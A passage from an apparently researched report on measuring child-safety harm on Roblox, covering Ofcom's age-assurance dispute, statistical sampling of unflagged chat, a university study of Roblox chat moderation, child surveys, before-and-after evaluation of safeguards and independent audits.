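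Roblox replied that neither the Act nor Ofcom's code on protecting children specifically requires it to use such checks. It argued that a service's measures need only be proportionate to the risks in its latest risk assessment, and that a service can choose suitable alternatives to the measures in Ofcom's codes. Roblox described its participation as voluntary and said that listing a safeguard in its response did not mean it accepted a legal duty to have it.

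In *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (21 May 2026), Ofcom welcomed Roblox's "innovative approach" but wrote that the protections "will only work robustly when backed up by highly effective age assurance". The report did not assess whether Roblox had complied with the law. Ofcom accepted that services may use alternative measures, and that the Act does not require highly effective checks to enforce a minimum age. The latter point matters less for Roblox, which admits children from age five, than for services that ban anyone under 13.

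The report is also unclear about whether Roblox's checks already meet the standard. Its overview states that Roblox has introduced highly effective age assurance, but a later table attributes that claim to Roblox. In its published response, Roblox never describes its checks as highly effective. It says it evaluated the face check for "accuracy, reliability and robustness, among other considerations", without mentioning fairness.

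Roblox now tries to tell children of different ages apart. In 2024, Ofcom saw "limited independent evidence" that age checks could do this to a highly effective standard, Biometric Update reported. But in June, Griffiths (2026), who leads Ofcom's online safety work, wrote to the government that checking whether someone was 16 should be feasible, though fewer methods would work than at 18. Credit card checks, for example, would not.

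In October Ofcom named four methods that could be highly effective at checking whether someone is 16 or over: facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* (2026). Ofcom assessed these methods for Britain's planned ban on social media for under-16s, so its assessment does not show that Roblox's version of the face check is effective. It also covers only one of the age boundaries Roblox uses. Few children have a bank account or photo ID that could show whether they are eight or nine, so Roblox has to rely on the face check and parents at the ages where Ofcom had found little evidence.

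Roblox may be right about the law, but Ofcom is clearly right that age-based rules cannot work well if the ages are wrong. The legal question still matters because a company can legally relax a voluntary check, and a regulator has less power to demand proof that the check works. Roblox made its argument before Ofcom published stricter rules on child sexual abuse material on 16 November 2026, so the legal position may have changed since then.

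## Measuring the harm that moderation misses

Age checks, contact rules and detectors all let some harm through. A platform knows how many accounts and messages it has removed but cannot tell from those numbers how much harm remains.

The number of grooming accounts a platform closes can rise whether the number it misses is rising or falling. Suppose a platform reports closing 900 grooming accounts in one quarter and 1,200 in the next. If there were 1,000 grooming accounts in the first quarter and 1,500 in the second, the number it missed rose from 100 to 300. If there were 1,800 and then 1,500, the number it missed fell from 900 to 300.

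Reports from players have a similar weakness, because most children do not make them. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) found that only 12% of 11- to 17-year-olds in the UK had reported harmful content they saw to the service, although 87% of children knew they could. In Australia, eSafety's *The risks and benefits of online gaming for children and young people* also found that few young gamers with bad experiences had reported them to the platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at the image-sharing site Pinterest, found only a weak correlation between user reports and direct measurements of how often people saw harmful content.

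### Random samples of unflagged conversations

The most direct way to find missed harm is to have trained people read a random sample of the conversations the system did not flag. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) similarly estimates recall from a random sample of the whole stream of posts on Bluesky, a social network where posts are mostly public. Only Roblox could draw such a sample from all of its chat.

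If a share p of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that n random ones include no harmful case is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n that chance is about 5%, so the 95% upper limit on p is 3/n, as it was for false alarms. Finding no harm in 3,000 conversations therefore gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000. On a platform with 10 million conversations a day, a rate at that limit would mean about 10,000 harmful ones a day.

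To show that the rate of harmful conversations is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 conversations and find no harmful ones. At ten minutes each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about a year for 28 people. If they found a single harmful conversation, they would need to read about 474,000 in total to support the same claim.

Even 300,000 clean conversations would be weak evidence that a grooming detector works. On the imaginary platform from the earlier detector test, 100 of the 10 million daily conversations were grooming, or 1 in 100,000. If the detector caught none of them, a random sample of 300,000 would contain three grooming conversations on average, but would still have a 5% chance of containing none. To show that no more than ten of the 100 got past the detector, the company would need about 3 million clean conversations.

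These limits also assume that reviewers recognise grooming whenever they see it. If they recognised only 60% of cases, 3,000 apparently clean conversations would give a limit of about 1 in 600. Reviewers would recognise more grooming if they read everything two users said to each other over several weeks instead of a single chat. But text samples leave out speech, and Roblox carries over a million hours of voice chat a day, according to the ESA, the American games industry's trade association. Text samples also leave out whatever happens after a child moves to another app.

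Some platforms could not draw a full sample. Epic receives Fortnite voice recordings only when a player makes a report, so it has no unreported speech to sample. On Minecraft's community servers, each operator would have to keep the chat and agree to share it.

### Sampling more of the risky conversations

A company can cut the cost by reviewing a larger share of the conversations that a classifier rates as risky, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Every conversation must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A harmful conversation that had a 1-in-5 chance of selection counts as five, and one that had a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100.

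The table applies this to 10 million imaginary unflagged conversations, 1,000 of which are harmful. The classifier gave most of the harmful ones fairly high scores, though not high enough to flag them.

| Classifier score | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful cases found | Each counts as | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| Remaining 99% | 9,900,000 | 99,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
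| Total | 10,000,000 | 119,000 | 181 | | 1,000 |

The estimate has a margin of error of about 230 either way. An ordinary random sample would need nearly 700,000 conversations to be as precise, so weighting reduces the review work by more than four-fifths. Correcting for the weighting is essential because harmful conversations make up 0.15% of those reviewed, 15 times their true share.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where finding one more case would add 100 to the estimate. The company still can't skip that group, because a classifier gives low scores to the kinds of grooming it does not recognise. If the reviewers had found no harmful conversations in their sample from that group, as many as 300 could still have been among its 99,000 conversations.

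Pinterest has used this method every day for over a year. The method gives each item a sampling weight of C^ν × (s^γ + ε), where C is the number of views and s is the risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and the small constant ε ensures that any viewed item can be sampled, even if its risk score is zero. Dobi and colleagues report that, for three types of harm, using risk scores as well as views made harmful items 6 to 11 times more common in the samples.

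The researchers also ran simulations to find the method's limits. Setting γ to 1 instead of 0 narrowed the margin of error by 46%, about as much as reviewing more than three times as many items would. Setting it to 4 made the margin almost three times as wide as at 1, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected then counted for too much. When they made the classifier worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the margin of error grew by up to 63%, so more items would need review to reach the same precision.

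Pinterest has a language model label the sampled items, at about 5% of the cost of human review. This introduces a different problem when harm is rare. If the true prevalence is θ, the model's recall is r and its false-positive rate is f, the measured prevalence is rθ + f(1 − θ). With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Subtracting f and dividing by r − f recovers the true figure:

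(0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%

This correction would not work well for grooming. At a true prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the same model would report about 101 in 100,000, and a tiny error in the estimate of f could be larger than the true prevalence. People would have to check every conversation the model labelled as grooming and a sample of those it labelled harmless.

An image on Pinterest is also much easier to judge than weeks of chat. Pinterest keeps the prevalence of sensitive harms confidential, so the public can examine how the company measures them but not how common they are.

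### Comparing what two sources find

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. A platform can estimate its number of groomers in the same way, by comparing two sources that identify them. Suppose that in one month a detector finds 200 groomers, players report 150, and 60 appear on both lists. Players reported 60 of the detector's 200, or 30%. If players report the same share of all groomers, the total is 150 / 0.3 = 500. The two lists contain 290 different people, so both sources missed about 210.

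Estimating the number of offenders from the overlap between detector flags and user reports takes little work, but it is reliable only if the two sources are independent. Both are likely to find blatant offenders, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the platform closes accounts as soon as the detector flags them, users have no chance to report those people, so the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. The two sources may never find patient groomers whose messages look ordinary and whose victims trust them. If the estimate were 500 and there were another 500 groomers like this, the real total would be 1,000, but you could not tell this from the two lists.

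Roblox could try this with Sentinel and player reports, but it would need to count the cases found by both. The resulting estimate would be a useful check on other estimates, but too uncertain to support a safety claim alone.

### Two million messages from four Roblox games

The best outside evidence on what gets past Roblox's text filter comes from *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, which researchers at the University of Arizona and Arizona State University released in May 2026. They recorded public servers in both the 9+ and 13+ age settings of four popular games: Adopt Me!, Berry Avenue RP, Brookhaven RP and Royale High.

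Roblox gives outsiders no direct access to chat data, so the researchers used software that joined servers, recorded the chat window, reconnected every hour and converted the images to text. In a test on two hours of video, the software recovered 92% of the messages that the researchers had transcribed by hand. The recordings, made in 2024 and 2025, produced 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. A university ethics board approved the study, but the players did not know about it.

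The software read chat as it appears to players, with hash marks in place of text that Roblox's filter had blocked. About 4.3% of messages had some text masked. Roblox reports violations in only 0.01% of messages, images and other items, so it presumably does not count every masked word as a violation. The study could not measure the filter's recall because nobody outside Roblox can read the masked text.

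The researchers divided the messages into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, which they called conversations. Two people labelled a random sample of 2,000 and settled their disagreements by discussion. They excluded 33 that were not in English, and judged 287 of the rest unsafe and 1,680 safe. The researchers used these labels to choose a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to search the full set. It had a precision of about 32% and a recall of 71%. These figures apply to the search model, not to Roblox's filter.

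The model marked 5,208 conversations as clearly unsafe. In principle, multiplying that number by the model's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing the result by its recall adds back the cases it missed. But the estimate changes a lot depending on which precision and recall figures are used.

| Calculation | Share of conversations that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5,208 clearly unsafe × 31.39% precision ÷ 71.43% recall, out of 38,856 | 6% |
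| 5,208 clearly unsafe × 73% confirmed by people ÷ 71.43% recall, out of 38,856 | 14% |
| 12,023 with any sign of risk × 31.93% precision ÷ 71.43% recall, out of 36,857 | 15% |
| 287 unsafe out of 1,967 that people labelled | 15% |

The 6% is wrong because the researchers measured precision and recall under a looser rule, which counted every label except "Absolutely SAFE" as unsafe. Under that rule, the model flagged 12,023 conversations. The 14% is closer because the 73% comes from people checking the conversations marked clearly unsafe, but its recall still comes from the looser rule. With figures that all use the same rule, the calculation gives the same result as the direct count, though the two are not independent because the precision and recall came from the same labelled conversations. The direct count of 14.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, is the simplest and best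 estimate.

Several of the paper's totals do not add up, although this barely affects the estimate. The messages for the four games sum to 1,941,005, about 100,000 short of the stated total, and the model's labels sum to 36,857 conversations, about 2,000 short. Both gaps match the size of the hand-labelled sample, which the researchers may have left out. The paper gives precision as both 31.39% and 31.93%, but only the second fits the reported F1 score. The masked messages sum to 88,723, but the stated total is 88,273, probably because someone swapped two digits.

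Two other discrepancies are harder to explain. The categories of harm sum to 6,780, but the stated total is 7,254. Seven days of continuous recording for each game and age setting would come to 1,344 hours, but the researchers report 336. The table of reviewed conversations also has rows that sum to 537 instead of the stated 440. The stated total is probably right, since it equals the number of conversations that people confirmed plus the number they rejected.

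In that review, people read 440 conversations that the model had marked clearly unsafe and confirmed 322 of them, or 73%. The confirmed cases included grooming, sexual content, bullying, hate speech, threats, talk of self-harm and requests for personal information. They confirmed 37 of the 40 conversations flagged as attempts to move a conversation off Roblox, 54 of the 80 flagged as grooming and 39 of the 80 flagged as sexual content. A small number of users sent most of the messages that Roblox had masked, and some users adapted to the filter after it blocked them.

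Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* reported that grooming was the most common pattern in the reviewed sample. This is partly because the researchers read more conversations from that category than from most others. Across the full set, the model detected swearing (1,425 conversations) and bullying (1,350) more often than grooming (1,255).

### Why 15% is not a rate for all of Roblox

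"Unsafe" covered much more than serious harm. The model's instructions counted mild swearing such as "damn" and any talk of sexuality as unsafe. The grooming category included questions about age or gender, and the researchers had no way to know whether the person asking was 10 or 40. People read 80 of the 1,255 grooming labels. If they would have confirmed the same share of the rest, about 2% of conversations would count as grooming. It would be a serious mistake to conclude that adults were trying to abuse children in one of every 50 conversations.

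The rate also depends on the size of the blocks. A block of 50 lines can include many players, and one unsafe line could be enough to make the whole block unsafe. If unsafe lines were scattered at random, about one line in 320 would need to be unsafe to produce the 14.6% rate. Splitting the same chat into blocks of 10 lines would give a rate of only about 3%.

The four games were also among the most popular on Roblox, and all of them encourage players to talk. The study did not cover private servers, voice, or chat outside games. It measured only English and predates Roblox's age checks for chat. The rate today could be lower in the same games, or higher in places the researchers could not record.

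The model's precision would not carry over to other games either. It wrongly flagged about 26% of the safe conversations in the labelled sample. At that rate, its precision would be under 3% in a game where 1% of conversations were unsafe. The 73% from the manual review has a different weakness, because the reviewers' method was good for discovering types of harm but poor for counting them. They took conversations evenly from each game and age setting, whatever its size, and stopped when they no longer found new kinds of violation.

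The researchers call their findings a lower bound because their model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations. That description is fair for the cases that people confirmed, but not for the model's raw counts, which include many false alarms. The researchers also infer that Roblox mostly judges messages without considering a user's history. That may be too strong, since Roblox's *Safety tools* page describes warnings, temporary blocks and bans for users who repeatedly try to send prohibited messages, and Sentinel has combined each user's messages since late 2024.

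The study still shows that, in these games, people could easily find unsafe conversations that the filter had let through. The researchers were sharing their findings with Roblox when they published. Help Net Security's article included no response from Roblox, and the company does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Surveys of children

Surveys can capture harm that never appears in a platform's records, including what happened after a child moved to another app. But the results depend heavily on the wording. In a late 2025 survey, Ofcom first asked children an open question about upsetting content and then showed them a list of harmful types, and the share who said yes tripled after they saw the list.

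How a survey defines grooming matters just as much. eSafety asked about fairly specific behaviour in *The online experiences of children in Australia*, while the small survey described in Adelaide University's *Grooming related messages reach almost two thirds of children* also counted friendly questions from strangers. An Irish survey reported by Careers News is useful because it included younger children.

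| Survey | Sample | What the question covered | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, open question | UK children aged 11–17 | Content on an app, website or online game in a four-week period that seemed inappropriate and made them upset, scared or uncomfortable | 24% |
| Ofcom, with a list | The same children | Any of 18 to 20 kinds of harmful content in a four-week period | 73% |
| eSafety | 3,454 Australians aged 10–17, nationally representative | Grooming-type behaviour at any time | 17% |
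| Adelaide University | About 300 Australians aged 10–17 | Grooming-related messages, including strangers discussing shared interests or asking about the child's life | Almost two-thirds |
| Careers News | Irish children aged 8–12 | Harmful content that bothered or upset them, such as scams, harassment, horror or sexual material | 25% |

In Ofcom's survey, a quarter of children named Roblox as a place where they had seen harmful content, the same share as WhatsApp. Ofcom's other figures suggest this is a quarter of those who had seen any such content, or about 18% of all 11- to 17-year-olds. Some 13% had come across it while playing an online game. In an Irish survey, 23% of the affected 8- to 12-year-olds named Roblox, second only to YouTube at 37%. Both surveys asked mainly about content, so neither measures how common grooming is.

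The Australian survey comes closest to measuring grooming. eSafety defined grooming-type behaviour as acts such as asking a child for nude images or about their private parts, by an adult or by another child at least four years older. Among those aged 10 to 15, 14% had experienced it, and just over 60% of that group said the latest incident happened on social media. Games could therefore account for at most about 40% of the latest incidents, and probably less, since some are likely to have happened on messaging apps. Early results in EducationHQ's *Keyboard creeps major new study reveals online groomers targetting kids* put the share affected in the past year at one in ten.

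The survey's one in ten equals 10,000 per 100,000 children a year, far above the limit of 20 per 100,000 every three months in the imaginary assurance case. But the survey counts even a single sexual question from a stranger, while the assurance case counts only relationships built for abuse. A platform should measure both. The incidents in the survey are common enough for an ordinary survey to track, and changes in how often they happen could warn of changes in how often these relationships form.

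Serious grooming is too rare for surveys of the usual size to measure reliably. EU Kids Online (2026) questioned 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. If 20 in every 100,000 children had been groomed, the sample would include about six victims. If one child in 1,000 also misunderstood the question and wrongly said yes, the survey would show 100 false cases per 100,000 children, five times the number of real ones.

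None of these surveys can test a claim about one gaming platform. To do that, an independent organisation would have to draw a random sample of the platform's young users and ask about specific acts in the past three months, including where the child first met the person involved and where the contact continued. Children should be able to answer in private, because a parent's presence will stop some from reporting sexual contact. Interviewers would also need to follow up on serious answers to correct misunderstandings and help children in danger.

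### Police and helpline cases

Police files contain the strongest evidence about individual victims, often including messages from several apps. But they are a poor basis for estimating how common harm is, because most cases never reach the police. EducationHQ reported that only half of the Australian children who experienced grooming told anyone, and many of those presumably told a friend or parent. Helpline records include some children who avoid the police, but only those who know about the service and choose to call.

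Case numbers can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. In 2026 Roblox told Senator Grassley that it had changed its threshold for reporting to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, to reduce reports that investigators could not use. The number of reports it files could therefore fall even if just as many children were harmed.

Police cases are more useful for checking whether a platform's safeguards worked. For each victim who met an offender on the platform, the company can look up whether its systems flagged the offender before the first sexual request or the move to another app. If the police have 200 such cases and the company flagged the offender in time in 120 of them, its recall appears to be 60%.

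But if 80 of those investigations began with the company's own report, the company must have flagged them. It flagged only 40 of the other 120, or 33%. The 33% rate is the fairer measure, and it could still be too high, since the police are more likely to learn about careless offenders than careful ones.

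## Finding out whether a safety change reduced harm

A platform can measure its residual harm before and after introducing a safeguard. If harm falls, the safeguard may have worked, or there may be another reason, such as the end of the school holidays or a hit game losing players. To estimate the safeguard's effect, the company has to work out how much harm would have happened without it.

### What a rise in reports can mean

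A rise in reports can mean more harm, better detection or easier reporting. For example, if a platform's grooming reports rose from 300 to 450 in a quarter, cases may have risen from 1,000 to 1,500 with 30% reported both times, or fallen from 1,000 to 750 while the share reported doubled from 30% to 60%.

Better detection could greatly affect how many reports Roblox sends to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The company's algorithms prompt 75% of those reports, safety chief Matt Kaufman said in S&P Global's *Roblox pushes lawmakers to coordinate child safety across platforms* (2026).

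A fall in reports can be just as misleading. Roblox told Senator Grassley in April 2026 that it would probably not report someone to the center just for suggesting a move to another service, and gave this as an example of why the public might report more sadistic exploitation on Roblox than the company does. If a new safeguard made offenders leave the platform sooner, Roblox could file fewer reports even though just as many children were harmed.

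Measures that the change does not itself affect can help tell these explanations apart.

| Reason reports rose | Random sample of all chat | Confidential survey of children | Police cases that began without a platform report |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm | Harmful share rises | More children describe harm | The platform had flagged about the same share of offenders |
| Better detection | Little change at first | Little change at first | The platform had flagged a larger share |
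| Easier reporting | Little change at first | Little change at first | More victims had used the report button |

The sample of chat used to measure harm has to include flagged messages. A better detector flags more of the harmful messages, so the harm in unflagged chat falls even when the total stays the same. Reviewers also need to use the same definitions of harm before and after the change.

The choice of denominator also affects the result. Suppose 10 million children use a platform's chat and 2,000 are groomed, a rate of 20 per 100,000. The platform then introduces age checks, four million children lose access to chat, and the number of victims falls to 1,500. The rate among children who still chat has risen to 25 per 100,000, but the rate among all 10 million has fallen to 15. A company evaluating a restriction on chat should calculate the rate among all children on the platform, including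 those who lost access.

### A worked before-and-after comparison

In this invented example, a platform requires age checks for chat in country A from January and in country B from July. An independent organisation surveys 20,000 children in each country in December and another 20,000 in March. It asks the children whether anyone they first met on the platform has sent them a sexual message on any service in the past three months.

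| Country | Yes in December | Yes in March | Change | Platform's reports, October–December | Platform's reports, January–March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with checks from January | 2.0% | 1.4% | −0.6 points | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| B, without checks until July | 1.8% | 1.6% | −0.2 points | 900 | 910 |

Harm also fell slightly in country B, which had no checks. If harm in country A would have fallen by the same amount without the checks, to 1.8%, then the checks reduced it by a further 0.4 percentage points, or about 22%. This method is called difference in differences. Someone using only country A's survey would credit the checks with a 30% reduction, while someone using only its reports would conclude that harm had risen by 30%.

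The margin of error is about 0.36 points either way, so the true effect could be almost zero or nearly twice the estimate. If each survey had covered 5,000 children, the margin would be 0.72 points, and the result would be consistent with no effect.

That margin covers only the chance involved in choosing children for the survey. The comparison also assumes that, without the checks, harm would have changed equally in both countries. Several earlier surveys would show whether harm had been changing similarly in the two countries, and including more countries would reduce the risk that one local event explains the result. The countries also need to be reasonably separate, because the comparison would exaggerate the benefit if offenders blocked in country A turned to children in country B.

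### Staged introductions and randomised tests

A company that cannot launch a safeguard everywhere at once can randomize the order in which countries receive it. Each country then serves as a comparison until the safeguard launches there, and the company cannot choose to start where it expects the best results.

Researchers could also compare harm among children just below and just above an age limit. Roblox gives a restricted Select account to a child whose age its face check estimates at 15.9, and a standard account to one estimated at 16.1. The check is imprecise enough that chance largely determines which account a child near 16 gets. This comparison would provide little evidence about harm to ten-year-olds.

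Randomised tests suit warnings and default settings. A platform could show half of its child users a warning when someone invites them to another app, and the other half a differently worded one. Roblox already has the means to run such tests. Its *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes large experiments to find out which game recommendations keep users coming back.

Grooming is rare enough that even a large test could miss an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 victims per 100,000 children, a platform would need about 1.1 million children in each group. It would need only about 73,000 in each to detect a fall from 2% to 1.8% in the share who give a stranger their contact details. The smaller test is more practical, but it is evidence of reduced harm only if less sharing of contact details means less abuse.

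Children also affect one another. If a warning makes one child suspicious of an offender, the child may tell friends in the group that did not get the warning, which would make the warning look less effective than it is. Assigning friends to the same group reduces this problem.

### When a comparison group is unacceptable

A company should not withhold a protection when it has good reason to think it prevents serious harm and could give it to everyone now. For example, it would be wrong to let adult strangers message a random half of nine-year-olds to see how many they abused, or to leave a suspected groomer's conversation unreviewed because the child was in a comparison group.

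Testing is easier to defend when nobody knows which option is better and every child keeps the existing protections. A test comparing two versions of a warning usually meets both conditions. An independent ethics board should approve the test, and the company should decide beforehand what result would end it early. Staff must help any child they find in danger, whichever group the child is in.

Ofcom has called for "an end to product testing on children". In the passage that Roblox quoted in its response to the regulator, this meant releasing AI tools without assessing their risks, which is different from carefully comparing two warnings. Giving everyone an untested safeguard is also risky, because parents could rely for years on one that does not work or even leads children to hide what they are doing.

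### Age checks for chat

Roblox (2025) announced that age checks would be voluntary in November, required in selected countries from early December, and required worldwide from early January 2026. According to *Roblox Enforces Age Verification for Chat Access*, the selected countries were Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, and more than half of daily users there had completed a check by the time the requirement reached the United States.

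This gave researchers about a month in which to compare countries with and without the requirement. Australia is a difficult case because its ban on social media accounts for under-16s began on 10 December 2025, which may have led some children to use Roblox to talk instead. School summer holidays also began that month in Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands is a better comparison, but a month in one country provides very little evidence about a harm as rare as grooming.

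Worldwide totals are even harder to interpret. Russia blocked Roblox in December 2025 and lifted the ban on 10 June 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Backs Down on Roblox Ban After Children's Complaints* (2026). The hit games of 2025 were losing popularity, and Mobilegamer.biz reported that Roblox had also changed its recommendations. Any of these could have changed the number of children at risk.

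The published effects are on business and communication. In its first-quarter letter, Roblox told shareholders that the checks had cut off chat for unchecked users, "diluted" it for checked ones and slowed the arrival of new users. Managers also said that a smaller share of users was communicating, according to a call transcript, *Roblox Corporation (RBLX) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

Ofcom asked Roblox for its assessment of the checks' results and their likely effect on future risk. Roblox replied in spring 2026 that it was "currently assessing" the overall impact because the checks were so new. It does not appear to have published any results on harm since. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, had said that the checks' success would depend partly on whether they evidently reduced harmful interactions.

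Harm on Roblox probably fell, simply because fewer people could chat. But switching off chat for users chosen at random could have achieved that too, so Roblox also needs to show that keeping age groups apart helps the children who still talk. Differences between countries could provide some evidence, since the share of users who have completed an age check is much higher in Australia than worldwide. Most of any fall in harm would come from the loss of chat where few users have been checked, while separating the ages would account for more of it where most have.

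Comparing checked users with unchecked ones in the same country would be a mistake, because users who want to talk to strangers have more reason to get checked and could suffer more harm even if the checks worked well. *My Wife Deleted Roblox*, a Deconstructor of Fun industry blog post broadly sympathetic to the company, reports that some parents completed the check for their children. Those children's accounts would be labelled as adults', so any figure for children would omit their experiences.

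Tests by outsiders provide evidence that does not depend on Roblox's reporting. Australia's eSafety found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without parental consent, according to The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026). This shows that one route to children was open, but not how many offenders used it.

Early in 2026, Roblox began using a language model to rewrite some chat messages into more suitable versions. It reported "a meaningful improvement in relevant safety metrics" but did not name the metrics or give any figures. If one of them was the number of blocked messages, that number could have fallen simply because Roblox now rewrites messages it used to block.

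### The children's accounts of June 2026

Roblox launched its Roblox Kids and Roblox Select account tiers worldwide in mid-June 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally*). *Roblox launches 3 age-based account tiers worldwide* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the United States had received them a month earlier. If so, researchers could compare the United States with other countries over that month, but Roblox's published plans had mentioned only a worldwide launch in June.

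Comparing children just below and just above the age limits at 9 and 16 would be better than comparing May with July. The May–July comparison would be almost useless because Russian users returned within days of the launch, many schools broke up for the summer, and Roblox had just introduced global chat. Since these accounts mainly restrict games, a suitable measure would be how many minutes children on each side of a limit spend in sexual or very violent scenes.

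Roblox told shareholders that the rollout was successful, but it does not appear to have published any effect on harm. It has published other numbers, such as the 11 million plays in three months of a game that teaches families about online threats (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox Family Zone gets 11M plays in 3 months*). A play count does not measure whether children who finished the game got better at recognising a groomer.

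### Switching off chat in the United Arab Emirates

Roblox chat has been off in the United Arab Emirates since September 2025. The National's *Roblox suspends in-game chat in Middle East* (2025) lists 11 other places where Roblox suspended it, including Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Lebanon. A fall in reports from Roblox chat in these places would not show that the suspension reduced harm, because nobody can use the chat to groom a child while it is off. The suspension reduced harm only if fewer children came to harm across all services combined, and neither Roblox nor the Emirati authorities appear to have published findings on that.

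Other changes happened around the same time. Husain's *Roblox chat in the UAE* reports that Roblox tightened its moderation of Arabic content and that Saudi Arabia made the company remove more than 300,000 games during 2025. The National reported that Kuwait and Qatar blocked the whole platform in August 2025, and Kuwait later restored access. The UAE never blocked it, so a survey there would be easier to interpret.

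If Roblox restored chat one country at a time, starting with older teenagers, researchers could compare users who had regained chat with those who had not, which the sudden shutdown did not allow. Surveys would have to start before the first country regained chat.

### Do restrictions push children to riskier services?

Roblox argues that its restrictions drive some users to less regulated services. Nicky Jackson Colaco, its head of public policy, said in April 2026 that children "will find ways to platform-hop." Kaufman added that nearly every serious incident the company identifies involves a move to another platform, because offenders know that Roblox monitors all communication and bans images in chat.

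S&P Global reported no figures from the company to support either statement. Police cases and FBI warnings show that offenders move children to other apps, but they were doing so long before Roblox required age checks, so this evidence doesn't show that the checks made more children leave. It is plausible that they did, since friends who can no longer chat on Roblox may use another app, although some of those conversations may have stopped instead.

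The company has an interest in making this argument, because it shifts some responsibility to other services and implies that stricter rules for Roblox alone would achieve little. Roblox was also lobbying at the time for a single federal law to override state laws on children's online safety. But Roblox introduced the checks knowing they would probably slow its growth, so the argument is not just an excuse for doing nothing.

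Researchers can measure displacement by asking the same children about every service they use. Suppose the survey in the worked example also asked about sexual messages from people whom children first met elsewhere, and the share of children reporting them rose from 3.0% to 3.3% in country A and from 3.0% to 3.1% in country B. The checks would then have reduced harm from people met on the platform by 0.4 percentage points but increased harm from people met elsewhere by 0.2 points. If no child reported both kinds of message, the net reduction would be 0.2 points, half the benefit measured on the platform alone. Confirming that this net reduction was not due to chance would take about 175,000 children in each survey.

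The checks might lead a groomer who met a child on Roblox to move the conversation to Discord sooner. If the survey did not record where each child first met the offender, this move would look like a success for Roblox and a failure for Discord.

A randomised test could also measure displacement without taking a protection away from anyone. Roblox planned to let all users coordinate during games with preset messages, which are hard to use for grooming. It could offer these to a random half of the children who have no chat, then ask both halves how often they used another app to talk while playing. If the children with preset messages used other apps less, that would be evidence that displacement happens and that preset messages reduce it.

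### When to assess the risk again

An evaluation describes the platform as it was at the time. Global chat, for example, now connects players on different servers of the same game, so a child can meet many more strangers than before May 2026, and earlier estimates of grooming may no longer hold.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| A new way to communicate | Who can reach a child | Contact rules, using test accounts, and residual harm |
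| A new model or threshold | What the detector misses | Recall and false-positive rate on the same test set |
| A serious incident | An assumption in the assurance case | Why each safeguard failed, and how many similar cases exist |
| New code words, or a sudden change in flags | How offenders avoid detection | A fresh random sample of chat |
| A new country, or a ban elsewhere that brings in users | Who uses the platform and in what language | Results for the new users separately |

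Roblox told Ofcom that it updates its risk assessments before significant launches and changes. It said it would "endeavour" to notify the regulator, although it did not believe the law required this. Roblox reviews projects for safety, legal, information security and external relations risks through an internal process called Trust by Design, but it removed the details from the published response as commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which changes it counts as significant.

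Numerical triggers would leave less room for argument about when to reassess. A company could commit to a new assessment whenever recall on its standard test fell by three points or weekly flags differed from the forecast by more than a quarter. It should also repeat the main measurements at least once a year, because offenders can change their methods too gradually to set off these triggers.

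## Independent audits and tests by regulators

A company could measure residual harm properly but publish a more flattering number. In an independent audit, someone outside the company decides what to measure, draws the sample and announces the result.

### Whether a safeguard exists, operates and helps

An auditor can check whether a safeguard exists, whether it works as intended, and whether it makes children safer. Each check needs its own evidence. The table applies all three checks to a rule that adults cannot message children without an approved connection.

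| Question | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule exist? | The written policy, the settings and the code | Roblox or another platform may not have switched it on in every country or feature |
| Does it operate? | Test accounts that try to message children over several months | Some adults may have accounts labelled as children's |
| Are children safer? | Surveys and police cases, with a comparison group | Something else may have reduced the harm |

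In SOC 2, an American framework that accountants use to audit data security, a Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers how well they operated over several months. Neither report measures whether the controls reduced data theft.

Companies also cite checks that cover only one component. Roblox told Ofcom about the laboratory certification of Persona's age-check technology, but that certification does not cover who uses an account after the check or whether Roblox's chat rules work.

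### How an audit works

The auditor starts by setting the scope and criteria in writing. The scope lists the countries, ages, features and dates the audit covers. For the imaginary platform with the five sub-claims, the criteria could be the five limits. If a criterion is vague, such as "adequate measures to prevent contact", the company and the auditor can argue afterwards about whether a friend request counts as contact.

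An auditor's independence depends mostly on its financial ties to the company. An auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and one that also sells the company other services has a stronger reason. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. A regulator can reduce the risk by choosing the auditor itself, limiting how many years one firm can serve, and banning the firm from selling the company anything else. The audit team also needs child-protection specialists and statisticians, whom an accounting firm may not employ.

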